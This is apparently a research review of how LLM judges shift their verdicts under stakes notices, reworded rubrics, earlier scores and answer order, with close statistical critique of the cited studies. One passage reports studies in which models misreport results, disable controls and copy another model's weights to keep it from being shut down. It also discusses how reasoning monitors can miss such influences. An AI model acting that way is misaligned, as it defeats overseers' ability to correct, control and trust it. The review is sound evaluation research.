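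System prompts affect refusals in a similar way. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt and recorded which safe and unsafe requests they refused. The criterion was lower under prompts that stressed refusing (0.30) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55), and the difference was in the same direction for every model. The largest significant difference in d′ between kinds of prompt was almost as big, at 0.21, but its direction varied from model to model. The newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 of the requests.

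Greater leniency improves accuracy on correct responses. Under the retraining notice, Qwen wrongly labelled 11 correct HarmBench responses unsafe instead of 15, and it missed 8 overtly harmful ones instead of 6. Its accuracy on those two tiers together rose slightly. The removal and deployment notices doubled its misses on overtly harmful responses from 6 to 12. That doubling lowered accuracy by only 4 points, but it may matter more to a safety team than the larger shift on subtly harmful responses.

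Mistaken verdicts are hard to identify on the subtly harmful tier. Gupta and colleagues say a cautious judge should flag these responses, but they call them "genuinely ambiguous" and report no human labels for them. With no notice, the three judges flagged only 33–39% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses. If some of these responses are harmless, some of the added leniency was correct.

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that look for errors in other models' reasoning. When the prompt included an earlier episode of auditing and repair, the models raised fewer false alarms, with no detectable change in their ability to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. A manual check of the alarms that disappeared found the change beneficial.

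### WildGuard and MT-Bench

The pattern on HarmBench does not carry over well to the other two benchmarks. On WildGuard, Qwen labelled 41.3% of the subtly harmful responses unsafe at baseline, so they were about as borderline as those on HarmBench. The retraining notice left that rate unchanged, and the other two notices raised it to 43.3%. Being borderline therefore did not by itself make these responses easy to push towards "safe".

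On MT-Bench, the notices made judging more lenient for some kinds of response and stricter for others. Under the deployment notice, the share of subtly flawed responses that DeepSeek-V3 labelled unsafe fell from 73.8% to 61.3%. This 12.5-point drop is larger than the 9.8-point "peak" in the paper's abstract. Under the removal notice, the share of refusals it labelled unsafe rose from 55.0% to 66.3%. All three judges became stricter on refusals under all three notices, though in one case by only 0.1 points.

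A uniform push towards leniency can't produce this. The judges were also probably using "unsafe" to mean "bad" here, since declining to answer an ordinary question is unhelpful but not dangerous.

DeepSeek-R1's results on MT-Bench are too sparse to use, because they cover only two tiers, with 9 to 13 responses per notice. Its rate on subtly flawed responses fell from 70% to 40% under one notice, a change of about three verdicts, and its rate on refusals rose from 60% to 80% under another, a change of about two.

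### How consistent was the leniency?

To show that leniency was systematic, Gupta and colleagues make 72 comparisons, one for each combination of three judges, four tiers, three notices and two benchmarks (HarmBench and WildGuard). They report that "unsafe" labels did not increase in 58 of them, which would be very unlikely if increases and decreases were equally probable. Their detailed results contain 46 decreases, 10 ties and 16 increases, so the count should be 56.

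Counting ties as lenient is a mistake. Six of the ten ties come from Qwen's verdicts on refusals, which it never labelled unsafe under any prompt, so its rate of unsafe verdicts could not fall. Without the ties, 46 of the remaining 62 comparisons show leniency, which would still be very unlikely to happen by chance if the comparisons were independent.

The comparisons are not independent, because the three notices share a baseline. If a judge happened to give a few extra "unsafe" labels in the baseline run, all three notices would appear to make it lenient. Averaging over the notices leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 show leniency, 5 show strictness and 2 show no change. A split at least this lopsided towards leniency would occur by chance a little under 1% of the time, though this calculation still treats judges that labelled the same responses as independent.

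Nearly all of the evidence comes from HarmBench, where 11 of the 12 average shifts are lenient and the other is zero. On WildGuard, six are lenient, five are strict and one is zero. The paper's summary doesn't show this difference. It gives average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points across the two benchmarks, depending on the judge and the notice, but averaging the detailed results gives −0.3 to −2.6. Some of the published averages match the averages for HarmBench alone.

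### Did the stakes cause the shift?

The notices added more than a statement of the stakes. Each began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the purpose of the evaluation before mentioning any consequence, while the baseline prompt had no added text. No control condition used a neutral notice of similar length, such as one saying the evaluation is part of a routine study. The leniency could therefore come from the mention of a safety programme or from the longer prompt.

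Wording alone can have effects at least as large. Some of Zhang's prompts used the same definition of harm and the same structure, and differed only in phrasing. Switching between them changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 20.1 points for one model and by 10.8 on average across six. The comparison with a single added notice is rough, because Zhang took the largest difference among several rewritten prompts, which tends to give larger numbers. Still, wording effects of this size make an average shift of two or three points hard to attribute to the stakes.

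*Prior Audit-Repair Context* included the control that Gupta and colleagues lacked, comparing the repair episode with filler text of equal length. The episode lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording. This shows that the content of surrounding text can make a checking model more lenient, though that content was not about consequences.

Random variation is a smaller problem for Gupta and colleagues' averages than for their individual results. Each judge saw each response once per prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed anyway. Those changes should go in both directions and roughly cancel in a large sample. But when a shift consists of only five or six net changes, random variation could account for much of it.

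A study of code review shows how much difference a noise control can make. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four commercial systems how likely 720 software patches were to fail their tests. One prompt said that the two possible errors were equally costly, and another that accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one. Costs should change the decision but not the estimate. A reviewer should reject a patch when its chance of failing is at least

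$$\frac{\text{cost of rejecting a good patch}}{\text{cost of accepting a bad patch} + \text{cost of rejecting a good patch}}$$

which is 50% with equal costs and 9.1% with the ten-to-one ratio.

When the costs changed, the stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in no common direction. Repeating the same prompt also moved them, and the new costs added only 2.0 to 6.8 points to that variation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the addition was not clearly above zero. One mechanism was visible in Mistral's reviewer, which sometimes gave the printed cut-off of 9.1% as its own estimate. It did so in 37 of 80 cases when the other evidence suggested that a patch was fine, and never when that number was absent.

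Because of this distortion, all four systems did worse under the ten-to-one prompt than if they had rejected every patch. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt and applied the 9.1% cut-off in code. This reduced the losses for every system, though mostly by rejecting nearly everything. This suggests leaving consequences out of the judge's prompt and handling them afterwards.

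The closest later work studies AI agents that protect each other and does not directly replicate the stakes experiment. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found that models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes misreport results or disable controls to keep another model from being shut down. *Peer preservation in LLMs, a replication and deep dive* found similar behaviour in five models, and about as much protection for a human employee who would be fired after a low score. In some of these tests, the model grades work that was designed to fail. These tests show that stakes can affect verdicts on clearly bad work, but they include no borderline work for comparison. The models also knew their history with the party they were grading, which gave them much more information that could sway them than a one-line notice would.

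### Leniency when a good score leads to deployment

The most surprising result was that judges were more lenient under the deployment notice. If a "safe" verdict helps to put a model in front of millions of people, a wrong "safe" does more harm, so a careful judge should need less evidence to say "unsafe". Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes makes judges avoid conflict, or that training from human feedback has made them generally agreeable, but they did not test either explanation.

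The result is less solid than it looks. Across HarmBench and WildGuard, the deployment notice made judges more lenient in 12 comparisons and stricter in 8, with 4 ties. On WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 became stricter in all four tiers, as the researchers had originally predicted. The retraining notice had a much more consistent effect, making judges more lenient in 19 comparisons and stricter in 2. The threat of permanent removal should have had the strongest effect, but it fell between the other two, with judges more lenient in 15 comparisons and stricter in 6.

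Other models have also responded to the stated severity of an error without regard to which error it was. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four models to classify patients' diabetes risk as high or low. The prompt said how many times worse it was to miss a future case than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse. Making misses worse should push answers towards "high", and making false alarms worse should push them towards "low". Answers moved in opposite directions, and followed the ratios in the right order, in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Most of the others reacted to the size of the number in the same way whichever error it described.

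This failure is not universal. In the emergency triage cases of *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), the cost ratios implied by the models' referrals rose and fell with the ratios in the prompt. Judges also respond in the right direction to a plain instruction. When the judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* were given the lenient policy instead of the strict one, almost all the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe. A notice about consequences contains no such instruction, so the judge has to infer how, if at all, to respond.

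### No mention of the stakes in the reasoning

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for mentions of the consequences, using words and phrases such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users", "consequence" and "my score". They report no match in any of 4,560 judgments, though their detailed results list only 3,460 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal this kind of bias.

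A count of exactly zero is suspicious. The search terms also included "production" and "permanently", and many HarmBench requests concern subjects such as chemical weapons and cybercrime. Thousands of passages of reasoning about such requests should contain some of these words by chance. Since none did, the search may not have processed the reasoning properly, and someone should rerun it before relying on the result.

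The general claim that judges rarely mention what influenced them has better support. *The Silent Judge* attached irrelevant labels to responses, such as old or new, or written by an expert, an ordinary person or a language model. The labels shifted verdicts, but the judges' explanations almost never mentioned them and cited the quality of the content instead. Those explanations were justifications given with a verdict, and may differ from the reasoning a model writes before reaching one.

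Models can also say openly in their reasoning that they are acting on stakes. In the replication of the peer-preservation work, an automated classifier checked Kimi K2.5's reasoning in the cases where it copied another model's weights to save it from deletion. In 99% of these cases, the model acknowledged that copying the weights conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for doing it anyway. Copying files is more deliberate than labelling a response "safe", so a monitor that catches the copying may still miss a label influenced by stakes.

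## Changing the rubric, showing earlier scores and showing the work

The experiment on stakes could not settle whether judges are easier to push on ambiguous work, partly because it had no independent measure of ambiguity and no check on how often verdicts change by chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, by Weng, Feng and Xie, has both and applies them to changes in the rubric, the written rules that a judge follows. Its judges read a trajectory (the record of an AI agent's instructions and actions) and label it safe or unsafe under a policy that changes while the trajectory stays the same.

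### How human labels define ambiguity

The main test items come from ASSEBench, where people labelled 1,476 trajectories twice, once under a strict standard and once under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a trajectory clear if the two labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Only about 10% are ambiguous, so the researchers drew 150 of each kind to have enough ambiguous ones for a comparison. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 300 under reworded policies. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash judged smaller samples with 50 ambiguous trajectories each.

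A trajectory that is unsafe by a strict standard and safe by a lenient one lies between two cut-offs. This differs from the ambiguity of an essay with a fine argument and terrible spelling, where teachers disagree about what matters. The labels therefore measure closeness to the cut-off at least as much as ambiguity, and the study can't separate those two explanations.

To control for chance, each judge evaluated each item three times under the same policy, at temperature zero. Pairs of identical runs disagreed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Ayyagari traced nearly all of this kind of difference between judges to how many items a judge's verdicts vary on, not to how evenly the verdicts split on those items. Weng and colleagues subtract the rerun rate from the rate of flips after a rewording. The subtraction matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed about 8%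 of its verdicts after a rewording and nearly 7% on identical reruns.

### A lenient policy in place of a strict one

Under the strict policy, there are no exceptions and the judge is to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy covers the same six kinds of violation, but the judge is to look for clear and significant ones and lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Each judge applied both policies to 150 clear and 50 ambiguous trajectories. The table shows how many verdicts flipped. It also shows the results for rewording, which exclude the flips expected from reruns.

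| Judge | Lenient policy, clear | Lenient policy, ambiguous | Rewording, clear | Rewording, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.7% | 70.0% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 34.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.0% | 78.0% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% | 25.9% |

The lenient policy flipped more ambiguous than clear items for every judge. But with just 50 ambiguous items, the gap is clearly larger than chance only for Gemini. Random variation can't explain the flips themselves, because 397 of the 398 went from unsafe to safe.

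Many of these flips are correct. People changed their own labels on ambiguous items when the standard changed, so a good judge should too. They gave clear items the same label under both standards, so a judge that flips one must disagree with them at least once. If the two policies matched ASSEBench's two standards exactly, an ideal judge would flip every ambiguous item and no clear ones, a gap of 100 points. Gemini flipped half of the ambiguous items and 30% of the clear ones, a gap of 20 points. The policies match the standards only roughly, but Gemini's gap is still far below the ideal.

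### New wording, same meaning

A good judge should not flip its verdict when only the wording of a policy changes. Weng and colleagues rewrote policies in three ways: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. In the third kind of rewrite, a rule that forbids sharing private information without verified authorisation first says that sharing is acceptable with authorisation, then that sharing without it is a violation. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy, including its exceptions and its threshold for harm.

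Rewording flipped 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate, depending on the judge. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku (6.4%) and DeepSeek (9.1%). The effect on clear items was above zero for all four judges. Gemini's figures in the table are too high because they count unreadable replies as flips. Without those replies, its rate on clear items is 6.5%.

Weng and colleagues conclude that ambiguity affects how judges respond to a new threshold but not how they respond to new wording. The first claim is better supported. Claude Haiku's 4.0% flip rate on ambiguous items is about six flips in 150 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be twice the rate on clear items. Rewording does flip clear items, but the data are too sparse to show that it flips clear and ambiguous items equally often.

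One possible reason a mild rewording can flip a clear case is that a case can be clear to people and still confuse the judge. In one of the paper's examples, an agent correctly refuses a plainly illegal request. DeepSeek labelled this "unsafe" under the original policy and in every rerun, then switched to the correct label, "safe", when an irrelevant exception moved to the front.

A rewording can also make the judge misread the rule. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), judges checked Korean customer-support dialogues against rules phrased positively or negatively. In one case, a judge identified the relevant behaviour but applied the negative rule backwards. Such an error can reverse a verdict on work of any quality. When two equivalent rules produce different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, so counting these disagreements gives a minimum error rate without human labels.

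Different judges mostly flipped on different items. For every pair of judges that Weng and colleagues compared, fewer than a fifth of the items that either judge flipped were flipped by both. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the judge least affected by rewording to the most affected, with 6.1% excess flips. A trajectory's distance from the cut-off therefore seems to depend on the judge and the policy as well as on the work.

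Inserting irrelevant version numbers and review dates into the policy also flipped 43 verdicts across the four judges, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. The flips affected 7.0% of ambiguous items and 4.8% of clear ones. These figures include random variation, but that alone would be unlikely to make so many of the flips go from safe to unsafe.

A judge can also pass a rewording test because it gives the rubric too little weight. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of a criterion for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% from a Llama model. The switch from a strict to a lenient policy guards against this problem, because a judge that ignored the policy wouldn't respond to the switch.

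Scores also depend on how the rubric is laid out. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the five score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. On one benchmark, 24% of GPT-4o's scores changed, as did 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The layout caused only part of this, because the researchers did not subtract ordinary variation between runs. The correlation with human scores rose slightly for both judges, so the new scores weren't worse on average.

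### A stronger judge

Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model than their four main judges. Rewording flipped 0.8 percentage points fewer of its verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did, so they found no effect of wording beyond noise. Switching to the lenient policy flipped 59% of its verdicts, all from unsafe to safe.

They nevertheless rate it "fragile", because 31% of its flips were on clear items under rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. That figure is not corrected for noise. In the sample design used for this judge, two-thirds of the ASSEBench items were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning (the other two deliberately changed the policy's emphasis), so 40% of random flips would fall in this category. The 31% share therefore does not indicate a special weakness on clear cases. However, the judge's verdicts differed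 6.3% of the time between identical runs, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on a single verdict.

### Most flips can fall on clear items

The study's sample contains far more ambiguous items than ASSEBench does. In 1,000 trajectories with ASSEBench's mix, about 100 would be ambiguous and 900 clear. At Gemini's flip rates, switching to the lenient policy would flip 50 of the ambiguous trajectories and 270 of the clear ones, so about 84% of flips would be on clear items. Ambiguous items would have to flip nine times as often as clear ones to account for half of the flips.

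A reviewer who reread only the 100 ambiguous trajectories would find flips in half of them, compared with 30% of the clear trajectories, but would miss the 270 flips among the clear ones. Those flips are more worrying because people gave the clear trajectories the same label under both standards.

Claude Haiku's rates for rewording give a similar result, with about 88% of excess flips on clear items. All of these changes can arise when different teams write the same policy. Strong deliberate attacks can get clearly bad work past the cut-off, so distance from the cut-off protects only against weak pushes.

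### An earlier score in the prompt

Some systems send rejected work back for revision and then show the judge the work's earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether seeing the earlier score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers that GPT-5.2 wrote to be "competent but not exceptional".

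One prompt gave no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text. They made 100 calls for every combination of judge, text and prompt at each of four temperature settings, for a total of 192,000 calls. The table compares the prompt with an earlier score to the prompt with no history.

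| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The average score fell for every judge, and the fall was statistically significant for all but Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1's average fell almost four times as much as Gemma's, but its pass rate fell by less. The threshold model predicts this if more of Gemma's scores than DeepSeek-R1's were just above 4.

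Many of the texts scored close to 5 without any history, so the ceiling might explain the fall, because even a disturbance that pushed equally in both directions would lower the average. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average baseline score of at least 3 but below 4.5. The history lowered the score in 50 of them, and the average change across the 60 was −0.227. Across all 160 combinations the average was about −0.247, which implies about −0.26 for the other 100. Closeness to the top of the scale therefore isn't enough to explain the fall. It may still contribute, because their estimate of how the effect varies with distance from the top is imprecise once they allow for differences between judges and types of text.

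The experiment included no clearly poor texts, so it provides little evidence about weak work. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark, which leaves two possible explanations for the effect. The judges may have become more severe because they knew the text had failed before, or the number may have pulled their scores towards it. For a text worth 1 with an earlier score of 3, greater severity would lower the score, while the pull of the number would raise it.

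The evidence is mixed on whether showing a judge an earlier score moves its own score towards that number. When GPT-4.1 saw an earlier score for one piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to about 4.36, and the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. On one summary, its score rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. Li and colleagues showed judges a sample answer with its score, and when that score was from 1 to 4, several judges tended to give the same score to other answers.

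The creative-writing example also shows that a large shift can leave a decision unchanged. The probability that GPT-4.1's score began with a 5 fell from 93% to less than 0.05%, a shift of more than 10 in log-odds. But the scores then began with a 4, so the text still passed. Kapetanovic and colleagues chose this example because the effect was strong, so it isn't typical.

The summary's average score fell by less, from 4.25 to 3.82, but this took it below the pass mark. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the history did not reduce the fall. It raised the scores both with and without the history, so the average fell from 4.50 to 4.04 and stayed above the pass mark.

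### An earlier label

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran a second test on 441 messages from a company's compliance system, each with a human label in one of three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 gave 65.8% of these the same wrong label when the prompt left that label out, and 81.5% when the prompt included it. For the 219 messages the classifier labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random. GPT-4.1 chose that label for 11.4% of messages when the prompt left it out and 18.7% when the prompt included it.

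The rate rose by 15.8 percentage points for the first group, the difficult messages, and by 7.3 for the second, but most of that difference comes from the groups' different starting rates. In log-odds the shifts are closer, at 0.83 and 0.58, and a shift of 0.58 would have raised the first group's rate by about 12 points. The rest of the difference may have nothing to do with difficulty, because a wrong label chosen by a real classifier is likely to be more plausible than one chosen at random.

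The warning worked better here. When GPT-4.1 was told to disregard the history, its accuracy on the second group was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Even so, it switched to the suggested wrong label on seven of the 163 messages it had labelled correctly without the history.

### An account of how the work was done

AI agents often describe the steps they took and the checks they made. The pooled results of Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier, illustrate how such accounts can move a judge's criterion towards rejection. Their full design also lets us test whether this push weakens when good work looks better to the judge.

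The researchers built 19 restaurant-choice tasks from real Yelp reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville that has good food and service and fits a budget. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and three open-weight models: MiniMax-M2.5, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-Next-80B.

The assistant's recommendation came with one of four accounts:

- no account at all
- a four-step summary
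- a walk through every requirement
- the same walk with an added claim to have rechecked one requirement, which was false whenever the recommendation broke it.

Half of the prompts labeled each review with the name of the restaurant it described. Each task had one correct and one faulty recommendation, and three runs of every prompt gave 4,551 readable judgments.

The judges rejected at least 94.7% of bad recommendations in every condition, and 98% of those rejections correctly named the broken requirement. This is good evidence that they were not just rejecting everything. It doesn't show that judges would catch an error that the reviews didn't reveal.

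Elaborate accounts increased false alarms mainly for the three open-weight judges. Length alone does not seem to explain this, because the fourth account was longer than the third but caused no more false alarms overall. In prompts without labels, about 60% of false alarms came with the explanation that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding labels eliminated that explanation and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds.

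Labels make a correct recommendation look better to the judge, which moves it further from the cut-off. If an elaborate account always added the same amount to the log-odds of rejection, we could predict its effect with labels from its effect without them. The last column of the table shows that prediction for the three open-weight judges.

| Judge | False alarms without labels | False alarms with labels | Predicted with labels |
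|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% | 5% → 11% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% | 26% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% | 25% → 85% |

The prediction is close for MiniMax, too low for Gemma and too high for Qwen. Each percentage comes from about 57 judgments of 19 tasks, so the errors may partly be due to chance. Still, Gemma's false alarm rate rose by slightly more percentage points when it started at 5% than when it started at 37%, so being far from the cut-off did not visibly protect its correct recommendations.

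A judge's stated confidence does not always help identify which rejections need checking. Gemma's confidence averaged 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it rightly accepted one. Qwen's averages were 94.4 and 94.9, so a reviewer who checked only Qwen's least confident verdicts would find few of its mistakes.

### Showing the reasoning itself

The effect can go the other way when the judge is given a model's real reasoning but no evidence to check it against. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess whether answers to factual questions were correct, first without the reasoning behind them and then with it. Reasoning can expose a mistake as well as push the judge. The table shows the results for 500 answers by Qwen3-8B, 23% of which were correct. The published figures have been converted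 to shares of the wrong and correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The weaker judge became more lenient, and the two stronger ones became stricter. In percentage points, Qwen3-8B seems easiest to push on wrong answers, with a rise of 36 points, compared with 11 for correct ones. Claude seems easiest to push on correct answers, with a fall of 34 points, compared with 21 for wrong ones.

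In log-odds, each judge moved by similar amounts on wrong and correct answers: +1.8 and +1.4 for Qwen3-8B, −1.0 and −1.3 for DeepSeek, and −1.6 and −2.0 for Claude. A push of roughly equal strength on both can therefore explain most of why one judge seems easier to push on bad answers and another on good ones.

Accuracy is misleading here. Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% when it saw the reasoning, but its sensitivity fell slightly, from a d′ of about 1.9 to 1.6. Accuracy improved because Claude rejected more answers, both correct and incorrect, and most of the answers were incorrect. On a set with mostly correct answers, the same change would have lowered its accuracy.

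The strong judges' strictness also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. Tu and colleagues found that every judge was more likely to accept wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3-8B.

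## Choosing between two answers of similar quality

When a judge compares two answers, the cut-off is the point where they are equally good. A pair is therefore borderline when the gap in quality between its answers is small, whether both are good or bad.

### Swapping the order

The standard way to push a judge that is comparing two answers is to swap their order. The order doesn't affect their quality, and the swap helps whichever answer moves into the position the judge favours, so the direction of the push is known. Zheng and colleagues used this test in 2023 and found that most judges of the time favoured the first position.

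Running both orders can give four outcomes:

- a *consistent win*, in which the same answer wins both times
- a *reversal*, in which the judge picks the same position both times, so the winner changes
- a *stable tie*, in which the judge calls a tie both times
- a *one-sided tie*, in which the judge calls a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other.

A reversal does not prove that order mattered, since verdicts also vary between identical runs. Suppose answer A wins with probability p₁ when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second. If the two runs are independent, then

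$$P(\text{first position twice}) - P(\text{second position twice}) = p_1(1-p_2) - p_2(1-p_1) = p_1 - p_2$$

Random variation adds equally to both kinds of reversal, so the difference between them shows how much A gains from coming first.

Suppose coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning and coming second subtracts 1. In the threshold model, swapping the order then reverses the verdict 61% of the time for two equal answers and 13% of the time for two answers that are 3 apart in log-odds. But with no order effect, random variation would still reverse 50% and 9% of these verdicts. A higher reversal rate among close pairs therefore doesn't show that order has more influence on them.

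### A gap measured from the judge's own verdicts

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how order effects depend on the quality gap between answers. It covers over 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those of a fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, the fixed baseline was human work.

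Judges gave consistent verdicts on 57–82% of MT-Bench pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench, so a judge's position preference on one task doesn't predict its preference on another. Consistency was lowest when a model won about half of its comparisons with the fixed opponent, and it rose as the win rate approached 0% or 100%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the quality gap between answers strongly affects order bias.

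However, they calculated the gap from the same verdicts whose consistency they were trying to explain. Out of n pairs, let W be the model's consistent wins and L its consistent losses. They counted every other pair, including reversals, as half a win, and defined the gap as the distance of the resulting win rate from 50%. This simplifies to

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|W - L|}{2n} \le \frac{\text{consistency}}{2}$$

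A gap of 0.4 therefore guarantees at least 80% consistency, and a gap of 0.5 guarantees 100%. Suppose a model's answers are all clearly better than Vicuna's. A judge that reverses its verdict on 10% of pairs and otherwise picks the better answer will measure a gap of 0.45. One that reverses on 40% will measure 0.30. The less consistent judge makes the same answers look closer in quality.

The finding is only partly circular, because the definition makes consistency high at large gaps but doesn't make it low at small ones. If one model clearly wins on half the questions and clearly loses on the rest, the gap is zero, yet a judge could be perfectly consistent on every question. The measure describes the average gap between two models on a task, so it can differ a lot from the gap between two particular answers.

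### Clearly different and closely matched answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it deliberately varies the gap in quality between answers. It uses two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. The easy set came from six models ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, while the hard set came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores from a separate model confirmed that the hard answers were closer in quality, and people took 10.4 minutes per comparison on the hard set and 7.3 on the easy one.

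Thirteen LLM judges then compared every pair in both orders, with ties allowed. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts disagreed, counting a tie in only one order as well as a reversal.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Average of all 13 | 14.7% | 41.3% |
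| Humans | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The inconsistency rate was higher on the hard set in 64 of the 65 combinations of judge and question type. Feng and colleagues retested one judge with answers from a different strong model, Qwen3-235B, and got almost the same result. The human figures are not directly comparable because they include disagreement between people, since different people judged the two orders.

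This is good evidence that verdicts are less stable when answers are close in quality. It is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because Feng and colleagues did not subtract random variation separately for each set, and random variation should also be greater on close pairs.

Some of the instability may come from ambiguous criteria. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had a judge write a rubric for each question and use it for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16%.

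### When a large gap looks small to the judge

Two answers can differ greatly in quality and still look alike to a judge that cannot tell which is right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released up to April 2026. One of its benchmarks, JudgeBench, covers areas such as maths and coding and labels answers by objective correctness. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items when the order of the answers was swapped.

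The averages obscure opposite changes in individual judges. Llama 3.3 70B, which matched 66% of JudgeBench's labels, changed its verdict 8% of the time on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6, which matched 96%, changed its verdict about 0.6 times as often on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench. The reason may be that a strong judge can clearly distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, while both seem plausible to a weak judge. Norman and colleagues report averages for whole benchmarks and do not group pairs by quality gap, so their results can't test this explanation directly.

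Repeating the same prompt would not reveal these problems. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it favored one answer position enough to move that position's win rate 19 points away from 50%, the largest position bias of the 21 judges.

A gap in overall quality may also be irrelevant to what the judge is asked. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, asked LLMs whether one of two conference papers was superior in a particular respect, such as theoretical rigour. Human reviewers' scores for the two papers always differed by more than one standard deviation, but the LLMs' verdicts were consistent across the two presentation orders only 77% of the time. Consistency rose only weakly with the gap in human scores, which is unsurprising because a much better paper need not be more rigorous.

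### Studies in which every pair is close

Yagubyan and a newer study of news summaries tested only closely matched answers and reported averages. They show how unstable verdicts on such pairs can be, but not how quickly verdicts become more stable as the difference in quality grows.

Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order randomised. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The verdict never varied on about 30% of pairs, but on 28% it differed from the most common one more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan also divided the questions into easy and hard, but defined difficulty by how often the verdicts differed, so that comparison cannot show what makes a pair unstable.

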